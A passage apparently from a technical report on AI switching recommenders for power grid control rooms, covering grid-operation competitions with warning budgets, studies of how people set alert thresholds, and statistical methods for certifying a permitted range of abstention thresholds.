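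The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 one-week scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Of the seven failures without a valid warning, six had a warning ten minutes ahead, which was too late to count, and one had a warning 75 minutes ahead. The late warnings often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. Judging by their scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, so guessing would have done at least as well.

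Some of the good timing was also luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last warning at about the right moment partly because they then ran out of budget, and they would probably have sent another if they could. The winner sent fewer warnings overall, 0.63 a day against the runner-up's 0.78. It had less than one unit of budget left, and so could not warn, 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the runner-up.

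Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet. They also tested a simple rule that sent a warning whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. Paired with an agent that never acted, the rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. Paired with a capable agent, it did so in only 10, because it used up the warning budget on problems that the agent went on to solve. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised the results to 21 with the inactive agent and 13 with the capable one. This suggests that a better recommender's failures may be harder to predict, because it no longer fails in the easy cases.

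These results describe AI agents from 2021, and no human operator took part. The designers chose the budget's size and recovery rate, so 1.5 warnings a day is not a measured limit of human attention. The budget is still a useful check on a design. If the invented control room faced ten situations a day like those in the replay, the recommender would abstain 5.5 times a day at a threshold of 0.90 and twice a day at 0.70. If every abstention sounded an alert and used one unit, both settings would exceed the budget. Most abstentions should therefore appear silently in the list of problems, with a sound only when the deadline is close.

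### Later competitions and AI4REALNET

Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) report in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that the 2022 competition focused instead on an energy mix with 40 percent wind and solar power. Warnings returned in 2023, in a competition organised by the French grid operator RTE and the Île-de-France region. According to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), agents now had to send an alert when they might not be able to handle a line failure in the next hour. This is closer to how operators already think, since they use the N-1 criterion to consider what would happen if a line failed. Agents also no longer had to predict exactly when a random failure would occur, which had caused many of the 2021 warnings to fail.

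RTE (2023) published scoring code that gave alerts a weight of 25 percent, operation 60 percent and the use of renewables 15 percent. Artelys, a software company that entered the competition, published a table of final scores in which its own agent came first because of its alert score. The next agent scored slightly higher on operation and much higher on renewables, but only 49 on alerts, compared with 61 for Artelys. However, van der Sar and colleagues name another team as the winner of the 2023 competition and place Artelys second. A reader cannot tell from a score of 61 how many alerts were right or how an operator would have responded to them.

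AI4REALNET, a project that runs until March 2027, has applied the idea to control-room software. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, lists uncertainty modelling and a component that tries to predict an AI agent's failures among the "alarm functions" of the project's open-source grid assistant. The operator's screen combines risk notifications with suggestions the operator can adopt. Bessa's February presentation gives no results for these features. The project plans to test them with people, and CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust.

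## Can operators choose a good threshold?

An operator allowed to lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would see the withheld coupler recommendation. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on things only the operator knows and partly on things one person in a control room can hardly find out.

### The case for local adjustment

The replay averages over 2,000 past situations, but the operator is dealing with the current one. The operator may know that the wind forecast has been wrong since morning, which makes every score less trustworthy. They also know how busy the shift is and how much time they have to check a switching proposal. Any of these can change the best threshold.

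Other warning systems let users adjust thresholds for similar reasons. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the example of children's intensive care, where normal heart rates vary with age and a single alarm limit would produce too many alarms for some patients. They also cite a 2002 study of forecasting software by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes. Users in that study were more satisfied when they could change the forecasting model, and those who picked an accurate model did better than people who were given the same model without a choice. But others picked poor models, so overall performance did not improve.

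### What one operator can't find out

Operators can know that conditions have changed but not how far to move the threshold. Time pressure, for instance, can raise or lower the best setting, and an operator can feel the pressure without being able to measure its effects. People also tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they estimate their own performance and workload, according to evidence cited in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022).

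*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) identifies two obstacles to choosing a good threshold. Users have difficulty working out the correct setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and they have difficulty collecting the information needed to work it out.

Grid operators face equivalents of both obstacles. They will probably remember an unsafe recommendation they spot, but they never see the sound recommendations that the threshold suppresses. Experience therefore tends to lead them to raise the threshold, even when it is already too high.

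Operators also gain experience with unsafe recommendations very slowly. Suppose the control room faces ten situations a day, spread over three shifts with one operator on each. At a threshold of 0.80, where 2.0 percent of the recommendations shown are unsafe, an operator sees an unsafe one about every 23 shifts. At 0.90, where the unsafe share is 1.0 percent, an operator sees one about every 67 shifts.

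An operator would need more than two months to see 100 recommendations at either setting, and the chance that none of them is unsafe is 13 percent at 0.80 and 37 percent at 0.90. A clean record is therefore plausible at either setting. The operator would need about 2,300 recommendations at each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between unsafe rates of 2 and 1 percent with a standard statistical test. That would take almost 12 years at 220 shifts a year, assuming the operator recognises every unsafe recommendation. Even if all the operators pooled their records, they would need more than two years.

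Raising the threshold after a bad experience will also usually seem to work. If an operator sees an unsafe recommendation at 0.80 and moves to 0.90, the chance that their next five shifts will pass without another is 93 percent. If they had left the threshold alone, the chance would still have been about 80 percent. Over those five shifts, the higher setting hides about three more sound recommendations, which the operator cannot count.

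### Which information helps

Botzer and colleagues tested whether better information would lead to better threshold settings. In their first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students sorted simulated products into intact and faulty ones. Their only evidence about each product was a red or green light, and they set the threshold at which the light turned red. They could change the threshold after every ten products, and they learned after each decision whether it was right.

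All the students knew the share of faulty products and the cost of each type of error. One group got no other information. A second group saw *diagnostic values* for each threshold they considered, meaning how often the light would turn red for a faulty product and green for an intact one. A third group saw *predictive values*, meaning how often a product would be faulty after a red light and intact after a green one.

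The researchers varied the share of faulty products between 15 and 85 percent. They also varied the costs, so that either a missed fault cost 120 points and a false alarm 50, or the reverse. The best threshold is higher when faults are rare or false alarms are expensive. This table compares how far it should have moved with how far the students moved it on average, on a logarithmic scale that ran from −4 to 4:

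| Change | Best shift | With diagnostic values | With predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults become rare (85% to 15%) | 3.47 | 1.18 | 3.63 |
| False alarms become the costlier error | 1.75 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Students with predictive values responded almost perfectly to the share of faulty products but hardly at all to the costs. Those with diagnostic values adjusted in the right direction for both, but less than half as far as they should have. Psychologists call this under-adjustment "sluggish beta". *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) cites examples from industrial inspection and the reading of dental images.

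Predictive values still gave the best results overall. The average loss per product was 8.67 points with predictive values, 9.87 with diagnostic values and 11.75 with neither, but only the difference between predictive values and neither was statistically significant. In a second experiment with 57 students, the losses were 7.48, 9.50 and 12.76 points, in the same order, and both displays were significantly better than no extra information. The students spent about the same time choosing a threshold whichever display they had, so extra effort does not explain the benefit.

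The second experiment also included a change in the share of faulty products and a change in the costs, which both required the same threshold shift of about 2.6. Students with predictive values moved the threshold by 2.9 when the share of faulty products changed, but by only 0.9 when the costs changed.

When the researchers asked how they chose, students commonly said they aimed for about 95 percent certainty about one type of event and about 85 percent about the other. That habit would lead to a poor setting on the grid. With a cost ratio *C* of 25, a threshold of 0.70 is far too low, but an operator might find it satisfactory because 96 percent of the recommendations shown are sound.

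Botzer and colleagues conclude that designers should calculate thresholds from a model and set them automatically whenever possible. When people have to set thresholds themselves, they can adjust them in the right direction, but their settings are likely to be far from the best ones.

An earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) was more encouraging. According to Botzer and colleagues, participants who adjusted their own warning threshold performed almost as well as those with an automatic optimal one, even though about 30 percent of the adjustments went in the wrong direction. They may have done so well because small errors near the optimum have little effect, as on the grid. Wrong adjustments would then do serious harm only if they were large or if several in a row went the same way.

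Grid operators have more information than a coloured light provides, but they lack the immediate feedback that the students in Botzer's study had after every decision. If those students still adjusted the threshold too little, operators are unlikely to learn the right setting from practice alone.

### Does the best threshold depend on the operator?

*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) reports that some tools already have adjustable thresholds but come with no advice on how to choose one. The paper tests whether the best setting depends on who is using the tool and how hard the task is.

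The study's 47 participants corrected spelling mistakes in four passages with the help of a simulated spell checker. Each person edited one easy and one difficult passage at a sensitive setting, and another of each at a more specific setting, which marked fewer words. The checker made the same number of errors at both settings, but it wrongly marked more correct words at the sensitive setting and missed more misspellings at the specific one.

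Averaged over all participants, the setting made little difference. After editing, the easy passages still contained 6.8 errors with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the specific one, and the difficult passages contained 11.6 and 12.0. But the setting made a larger difference for some editors. On easy passages, the better editors made 30 percent fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

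There is fairly good evidence that the best setting depends on both ability and difficulty, since their combined effect was statistically significant in three of the four analyses. The effect of ability alone was significant in only one of eight. The researchers also identified the better editors by their errors in the same four passages, so the 30 percent figure may be less reliable than it looks.

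Afterwards, 35 participants said which setting they preferred. They were not significantly more likely to choose the one that had helped them. Neither better spellers nor the people for whom the choice mattered most chose better than others. However, participants received no feedback on their performance, and they only stated a preference rather than setting a threshold themselves. Correcting spelling also has far lower stakes than switching equipment on a power grid, so the experiment gives a reason to test operators individually but doesn't show which setting suits them.

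A less skilled operator may need a higher or a lower threshold than an experienced one, as a grid example shows. With the earlier costs of €500,000 for carrying out an unsafe recommendation and €2,000 for missing a sound one, the best threshold is 0.85 for an experienced operator who carries out one in ten unsafe recommendations, and 0.90 for a trainee who carries out one in five. But trainees may also find it harder to manage without advice. If each sound recommendation hidden from a trainee costs €8,000, *C* falls to 12.5 and the trainee's best threshold is 0.80. The organisation would have to measure both effects in a simulator to know which threshold suits its trainees.

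### Newer studies of adjustable AI

Recent studies of AI tools provide more evidence about which settings people like than about which ones help them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The AI suggested where the arousals were, using a low threshold so that it would miss few. Three of the eight thought the threshold was appropriate, four wanted it higher, and one wanted it lower.

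Those who wanted a higher threshold complained that false suggestions slowed them down. One said they would rather add a few missed arousals than delete many wrong ones. But the professionals missed an average of 102 of the 160 arousals without the AI and 72 with it, judged by the clinical standard used to train the AI. The preference for fewer suggestions therefore seems to reflect the annoyance of deleting them more than how many arousals people miss. This fits Meyer and Sheridan's point about false positives, although Kraft and colleagues also thought a setting less focused on avoiding misses could be an improvement.

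Six of the eight participants opposed a slider that would let users adjust the threshold. Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three vetted presets instead. With so few participants, this is little more than a useful design idea.

However, people do not always object more to false positives. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Both were right half the time, but one's errors were mostly false detections and the other's were mostly missed requests. Users rated the version with more false detections as more accurate and were more willing to accept it. The paper suggests this was because ignoring a wrong highlight takes less effort than scheduling a missed meeting by hand. Users may therefore choose a threshold that produces more of whichever error is less trouble for them,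 even if the other error is less harmful.

The same researchers also tested a slider for the detection threshold. Of the participants who saw it, 87 percent moved it. Participants with the slider rated their sense of control at 5.62 out of 7, compared with 4.67 for those without it. Those with the slider gave their ratings before using the assistant at their chosen setting, so the higher ratings are not evidence that the settings were good.

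### What to show beside the control

If operators can't learn the effects of a threshold from experience, the control panel has to show them. Percentages work poorly because unsafe shares of 2.0 and 1.0 percent both sound low and don't account for suppressed recommendations. Counts per week put both kinds of error on the same scale. Botzer and colleagues also cite several studies in which people worked out predictive values better from counts than from probabilities.

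For the invented control room, with 70 situations a week, engineers can multiply each count in the replay by 70/2,000. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals, which allow for the limited number of replayed cases:

| Threshold | Shown per week | Unsafe shown per week | Sound suppressed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56 | 2.2 (1.7–2.8) | 9 (8–10) |
| 0.80 | 46 | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) | 18 (17–20) |
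| 0.85 | 39 | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 25 (24–27) |
| 0.90 | 32 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 32 (30–33) |
| 0.95 | 18 | 0.1 (0.0–0.3) | 46 (44–47) |

The intervals for unsafe recommendations are wide relative to the estimates. They are also valid only if future situations resemble those in the replay, so each operating mode needs its own table. A storm, for example, would change both the number of situations and the share of unsafe recommendations.

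The number of unsafe recommendations will vary more from week to week than the intervals suggest. At a threshold of 0.80, about 40 percent of weeks would have none, and about 6 percent would have three or more. A note beside the table could warn operators not to judge a threshold by one good or bad week.

An operator who is about to move the threshold mainly needs to know what the change would do. Before the operator confirms a move from 0.85 to 0.90, the panel could say:

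> This change will hide about 7 more sound recommendations a week. It will stop about one unsafe recommendation every 4 weeks (range: 2 to 10 weeks).

Botzer's students ignored costs when they had only predictive values, so the panel should compare the costs for the operator. If the organisation has set *C* at 25, the panel can also show that the change costs slightly more than it saves.

At the end of each week, the software could also simulate the withheld recommendations and list those that would have been sound. At a threshold of 0.90, a typical list would contain about 32 recommendations. Seeing them would counteract operators' tendency to remember only the unsafe recommendations that got through.

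*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) describes a similar interface, with controls for trading one type of error against another and the results shown as a table or as text. Its evaluation used online participants and interviews with six experts, not control room staff. A simulator test could give operators several situations with a known best threshold. Some would require a change because unsafe recommendations had become more common, and others because the consequences of errors had changed. Comparing operators' settings with and without the panel would show whether it helps them account for those consequences, which predictive values did not.

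Operators might do better if they did not have to choose a number. They could instead report the conditions they know about, such as an unreliable forecast or a shortage of time, and the software could propose a threshold within the permitted range. Operators would then not have to estimate error rates that they would need years to observe.

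## How should the permitted range be set?

If operators may choose any threshold in a permitted range, the organisation has to accept every setting in it, including the one it least wants them to use. In the invented control room, the organisation judges settings on the replay set of 2,000 past situations. Those situations are only a sample, so a setting can look safe by chance, and the approval procedure has to allow for that.

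### The procedure

The organisation starts by writing down two limits, a maximum unsafe share and a minimum coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) includes a similar minimum because a system can easily keep its error rate low by hardly ever answering. The control room sets its maximum unsafe share at 4 percent and its minimum coverage at 40 percent.

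Engineers then choose the candidate settings, here 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, before they see any replay results. They also freeze the recommender, its scoring method and the simulation that determines what counts as unsafe. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses a similar procedure for software that checks mathematical arguments, certifies only the complete frozen system. If the engineers later change how the score works, they have to test again.

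The replayed situations must also be new to the recommender. Yu and Liu divide their data into three parts. They use the first to train the system, the second to help set the candidate thresholds and limits, and the third only for certification.

Finally, the engineers test each candidate against both limits, with a margin for sampling error, and the organisation approves those that pass both. Sometimes none will pass. In that case, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) returns "NULL" instead of the least bad threshold. A control room should likewise approve no threshold and leave the recommender switched off until it has a better score or more evidence.

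### Why every setting needs the guarantee at the same time

Suppose the engineers test only a threshold of 0.90, using a test that wrongly passes an over-limit setting at most 5 percent of the time. That guarantee does not apply if an operator lowers the threshold to 0.80, where the replay shows 26 unsafe recommendations instead of 9.

Testing each of the five settings separately at the 5 percent level isn't enough either. If all five were over the limit and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be 23 percent. The tests share most of their data, so the true figure is probably lower, but still likely above 5 percent. People also tend to favor the setting with the best results, which are the results most likely to have benefited from luck.

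*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes the same problem for an analyst whose software returns sets of possible answers. The analyst asks for 95 percent reliability, sees that most of the sets contain every possible answer, and switches to 80 percent. The usual guarantee no longer applies, because it requires the analyst to choose the level without looking at the data.

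Operators will nearly always choose a threshold after seeing something, such as an empty panel or a bad recommendation, so the proof has to cover all the approved settings at once. If they all meet the limit, it doesn't matter which one the operator picks for the shift.

The simplest way to get such a proof is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowance for error among the tests. With a total allowance of 5 percent and five settings, each test may wrongly pass its setting at most 1 percent of the time. The chance of wrongly passing at least one setting is then at most 5 percent, however much the tests overlap.

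### Certifying the example

For each setting, the engineers know the number of recommendations shown, *n*, and the number of those that were unsafe, *k*. They calculate an exact binomial upper bound, also called a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of *b* that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=0.01$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer unsafe recommendations if the true unsafe share is *b*. At a threshold of 0.80, the solution is *b* = 3.1 percent. If the true share were that high, one replay in 100 would produce 26 or fewer unsafe recommendations among 1,300. The same method gives a lower bound for coverage.

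| Threshold | Unsafe / shown | Observed unsafe share | Upper bound | Observed coverage | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 64 / 1,600 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 80% | 78% | Fails on unsafe share |
| 0.80 | 26 / 1,300 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 65% | 62% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 16 / 1,100 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 55% | 52% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 9 / 900 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 45% | 42% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 2 / 500 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 25% | 23% | Fails on coverage |

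The permitted range is therefore 0.80 to 0.90. The 0.70 setting fails even though its observed unsafe share, 4.0 percent, is exactly at the limit. If its true share were slightly above 4 percent, about half of replays would show 64 or fewer unsafe recommendations, so the result is very weak evidence that the setting meets the limit. To pass, the setting would have needed about 45 or fewer unsafe recommendations.

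Testing two limits doesn't require dividing the 5 percent further. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any number of limits. A setting that breaks one limit is approved only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit, and the chance of that is still 1 percent.

The 5 percent is the allowed failure rate for the whole procedure, so if many control rooms followed it, up to one in 20 could approve a setting that exceeds a limit. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' image experiments, the most efficient version of their method broke its limits in 10 percent of runs, which was the full allowance.

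### Small choices that change the bounds

If the engineers forgot to divide the allowance, the upper bounds would be 4.9, 2.8, 2.2, 1.7 and 1.3 percent. The approved range would be the same here, but if the limit were 3 percent, they would approve a threshold of 0.80 even though its corrected upper bound exceeds that limit.

Dong and Shinnou's proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and an allowance divided among them, but their printed algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold and uses the full allowance each time. Engineers should program the version in the proof. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans many thresholds without dividing the allowance, but it explicitly claims no guarantee that holds for all of them at once, and it checks the chosen threshold on separate data.

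The formula for the bound matters even more in this example. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2n}}$$

to the observed share. At 0.80, the margin is 4.2 percentage points and the upper bound is 6.2 percent. All five settings would have bounds of about 6 percent or more, so the organisation would approve none of them. The simpler formula is valid but wastes evidence when errors are rare, because its margin is the same whether the observed share is 1 percent or 50 percent.

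An organisation might also be tempted to change the limits after seeing the table. If the maximum unsafe share were 1 percent, no setting would pass. If the organisation then raised the limit to 4 percent, it would be letting the recommender's performance determine how much risk it accepts. The bounds would still be correct, because their calculation doesn't involve the limit.

### Finding a threshold by search

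Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* introduced an older method, *Selection with Guaranteed Risk*, which searches for the threshold instead of testing a fixed list. The user sets a maximum error share. The software sorts the test cases by score, tries a threshold in the middle, and computes the exact binomial bound. If the bound is below the maximum, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Each step halves the remaining cases, so 2,000 cases take 11 steps, and each step gets one eleventh of the error allowance.

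Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used about 5,000 images to find the thresholds and another 5,000 to check them. With a maximum error share of 1 percent and an allowance of 0.1 percent, the software answered 79 percent of the new images and got 0.92 percent of those answers wrong. The error share on the new images stayed below the calculated bound for all six maximums they tried.

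The method suits a supplier who needs one threshold, but it is less suitable for setting a permitted range because it recommends only a single setting. The published proof is only a sketch, and it treats the threshold at each step as fixed even though the search chooses it from earlier results on the same data. Using a list of settings fixed in advance avoids this problem.

*Learn then Test* produces a range. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and approves the setting if the data reject that hypothesis. Users can then pick any approved setting, even if they use the same data to choose. The tests can use the Bonferroni correction, but Angelopoulos and colleagues found that *fixed-sequence testing* is more efficient when engineers know beforehand which settings are probably safest.

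In a fixed sequence, the engineers test the settings from safest to riskiest, using the full allowance for each test, and stop at the first failure. They can wrongly approve a setting only if they pass the first over-limit one they reach, because failing it ends the testing.

The two limits complicate this on the grid, because the setting with the lowest unsafe share also has the lowest coverage. A single sequence that started at 0.95 and tested both limits would fail the coverage limit immediately and approve nothing. The engineers could instead run two sequences, each with half the allowance, testing the unsafe share from 0.95 downwards and coverage from 0.70 upwards. The approved range would still be 0.80 to 0.90, but the upper bound at 0.80 would fall from 3.1 to 2.9 percent. With a limit of 3 percent, that drop would be enough to approve 0.80. The engineers have to choose the method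 before the replay, for the same reason that they fix the settings.

### Levels chosen after seeing the output

*Conformal prediction* methods give a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one with a stated probability. For example, a grid recommender might list several switching actions with a 95 percent guarantee that the best one is among them. Standard versions require the user to fix this probability beforehand.

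Sarkar and Kuchibhotla remove this restriction by making the guarantee hold for every level at once. They estimate the whole distribution of scores and put a margin around it that is valid everywhere. Their simplest margin is 3.0 percentage points for 2,000 cases and a 5 percent allowance. A list guaranteed at the 95 percent level therefore has to be long enough to succeed in about 98 percent of the replayed cases. Levels above 97 percent cannot be usefully guaranteed, because the list would have to contain every possible action. The proof assumes that all cases are independent and come from the same population.

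*Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) proposes a different method, for users who change the error level after seeing the results. In its hypothetical example, a physician's software lists seven possible diagnoses at an error level of 1 percent. That is too many to act on, so the physician accepts an error level of 2 percent and gets a list of three. To keep a guarantee after this kind of choice, the method uses *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers. When the assumptions hold, their average is at most 1, so an e-value can reach 20 at most one time in 20. The paper's e-value compares a new case's score, where a high score means a poor prediction, with the average score of all the cases.

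If α̃ is the error level the user ends up choosing, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Pr(\text{right answer missing}\mid\tilde\alpha)}{\tilde\alpha}\right]\le 1$$

This guarantee limits the average ratio of actual to promised error, so the actual error can exceed the promised error at some levels. Suppose a user chooses 1 percent half the time and 10 percent the other half, and the actual error rates are 1.5 and 5 percent. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1, yet the list fails more often than promised when the user chooses 1 percent. The guarantee would be too weak for an organisation that wants a firm maximum at each setting.

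The method's main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. This is weaker than assuming that the cases are independent and come from the same population. The method gives somewhat longer lists than a standard method would at a fixed level. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) credits earlier work by Koning with showing that tests require e-values to be valid when the level is chosen after seeing the data, so users who want complete freedom to choose the level probably can't avoid the longer lists.

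*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) fixes the size of the list and calculates the corresponding error level, which could suit an operator who has time to compare only three options. These methods are poorly suited to setting the permitted range, because they guarantee that a list contains the right answer, whereas the control room needs to limit how many displayed recommendations are unsafe. Since the control room offers only a few settings, testing each one is more direct.

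E-values could be more useful for repeated approvals. If the organisation ran a new replay every quarter with a 5 percent allowance, the chance of at least one wrong approval could reach about 19 percent within a year. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how to build conformal sets whose guarantee holds across any number of data batches. The batches can differ, as long as the cases within each are exchangeable.

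### Changing the threshold for a single case

The simultaneous guarantee covers an operator who sets the threshold for a whole shift, but not one who lowers it to reveal a particular withheld recommendation, because that operator is also choosing the case. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) separates the problem of choosing a threshold from that of choosing a case, and credits Sarkar and Kuchibhotla with work on the first. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a guarantee that holds on average over all cases can fail badly for the cases that a person or a rule picks out.

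Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 0.90 but lowers it to 0.80 whenever the panel shows an abstention. The operator then sees all 1,300 recommendations that score at least 0.80, and 2.0 percent of them are unsafe. But of the 400 that appear only at the lower threshold, 17 are unsafe. That is 4.25 percent, which is above the limit.

In the worst case, an operator would reveal only the hidden recommendations that are unsafe, and 26 of the 917 recommendations displayed, or 2.8 percent, would be unsafe. Using 99 percent bounds on the two counts behind that figure raises the worst case to about 4.6 percent. The calculation shows that approving three settings does not mean approving every way of switching between them, although nobody would choose that badly in practice. A control room could require operators to keep each new setting for a minimum period, such as an hour, so that they choose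 settings and not individual recommendations.

### Newer methods

Several methods published since late 2025 extend these guarantees. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide whether to answer and another to decide how many options to include. It looks for the shortest lists that meet both a coverage requirement and a risk requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with risks that do not always fall as the threshold rises. It studies choosing the lowest threshold with an acceptable risk, and derives an accuracy guarantee from a limit on how much a single case can change the result.

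Yu and Liu's certificate covers the error share, the share of cases answered, and the net benefit after subtracting a penalty for each abstention. The main addition is the net benefit. Their comparison table marks *Learn then Test* as not addressing errors among answered cases, but Angelopoulos and colleagues include an experiment on such errors in that paper. On one image collection, Yu and Liu's certificate could approve settings that answered 22 percentage points more cases than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it had no advantage on another.

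*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to keep a guarantee while the AI continues to learn. The software passes uncertain cases to a person, learns from the answers, and recalibrates its threshold as it changes. In four tests on language, vision, driving and robotics data, it needed 25 to 81 percent fewer human answers than other methods. Recalibrating this way could eventually spare a control room from repeating the full replay after every update. But the method assumes that the human answer is always correct, and an operator who has to find a remedy alone in the last ten minutes before an overload can't always be right.

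All of these methods also need future cases to resemble the calibration cases, apart from differences the method has corrected for. If they don't, the coverage limit can fail as well as the safety limit. In Ortiz (2026), *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, a threshold that let software answer 64 percent of questions let it answer only 54 percent after the number of video frames fell by two thirds.

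### The limit for rare events

Some organisations will want to promise far less than 4 percent. To prove that the unsafe share is below 0.1 percent with a 5 percent allowance, the replay must contain about 3,000 recommendations on display with none of them unsafe. The exact figure comes from the binomial formula with *k* = 0:

$$0.999^{\,n}\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge 2{,}995$$

If one recommendation is unsafe, the engineers need to test about 4,740 in total. If they test five settings and allow each a 1 percent chance of being wrongly accepted, each setting needs 4,603 recommendations with none unsafe.

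Only recommendations that pass the threshold count towards these totals. At a threshold of 0.95, where coverage is 25 percent, it takes about 18,400 situations to produce 4,603 recommendations. The invented control room handles ten situations a day, so this would take five years, and the network would have changed a good deal by then.

Raising the threshold for safety leaves even fewer recommendations for estimating the error rate. At 0.95 the replay has only 500, and even if all had been sound, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 0.9 percent. For a similar reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that let through fewer than 25 cases in their experiment on abstention.

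A very good recommender can also fail the test. If its true unsafe share were 0.05 percent, half the limit, it would have only a 22 percent chance of making 2,995 recommendations without an unsafe one. A control room that needs protection against very rare, very serious errors should therefore rely on the check of hard limits before display, and use the threshold to manage more common errors.

### Can simulated cases fill the gap?

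Engineers could generate 20,000 simulated situations in a few days, but the results would describe the simulator rather than real operations. *Careful Judge* mentions research that combines many measurements that are easy to obtain, such as simulator results, with a few real ones that are harder to obtain. The researchers use the real cases to estimate the simulator's error and correct for it.

This works well for estimating averages but doesn't remove the limit for rare events. Suppose the engineers have 500 real situations in which they know both the simulated and the actual outcome, and the simulator never classified an unsafe action as sound. With a 5 percent allowance, the simulator could still be missing unsafe actions in up to 0.6 percent of situations. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 percent would again take about 3,000 real situations. Simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses,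 for example by replaying substation faults that have happened only twice in the network's history. Engineers should report those results separately, because adding hundreds of deliberately difficult cases to the replay would change the unsafe share.

The binomial formula assumes that real cases are independent, but a single storm might produce several that are almost identical. Suppose the 1,300 recommendations at 0.80 were really 325 separate events, each counted four times. Six or seven of those events would be unsafe, and the upper bound would be between 4.4 and 4.9 percent instead of 3.1, so the setting would fail. The engineers could avoid this repeated counting by keeping only one case from each event.

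### Weighting errors by severity

The unsafe share counts every breach equally, whether a line runs slightly too hot for five minutes or a town loses power. The organisation could weight each unsafe recommendation by severity, from 0 to 1, and set a limit on the average weight. *Learn then Test* allows this, but engineers need a more general formula because the exact binomial bound no longer applies. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) handles graded losses with e-values.

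The organisation has to set numerical weights before the replay. Abdaljalil and colleagues only rank the errors, assuming that wrongly supporting a scientific claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one. A ranking is enough to design cautious rules but not to calculate an average.

A weighted average can also hide the most severe errors. Suppose that 25 of the 26 unsafe recommendations at 0.80 are minor, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the other, which would have cut off customers, has a weight of 1. The average weight over the 1,300 recommendations is 0.27 percent, the same as if there had been 35 minor breaches and no power cut. It is safer to keep the plain limit on all breaches and add a separate limit on severe breaches. The replay provides little evidence about severe errors, because one in 1,300 recommendations, with a 1 percent allowance, gives an upper bound of 0.5 percent, or one in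 200.

### The default setting and the size of the steps

The organisation must also choose a default from the approved settings. Botzer and colleagues found that people tend to adjust thresholds too little, so the default will probably apply most of the time. Because all three settings passed together, the engineers can use the same replay to choose among them. With a *C* of 25, Chow's rule selects 0.85, which also lets operators move one step in either direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually take the least cautious approved setting, which here would be 0.80. That makes sense if the only remaining aim is to answer more cases, but on the grid it would raise the total cost from 1,116 to 1,176 units.

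Finer steps raise the upper bound only slightly. If the engineers tested 26 settings from 0.70 to 0.95, one hundredth apart, the upper bound at 0.80 would rise from 3.1 to 3.4 percent. With 251 settings, it would be 3.8 percent, still under the limit.

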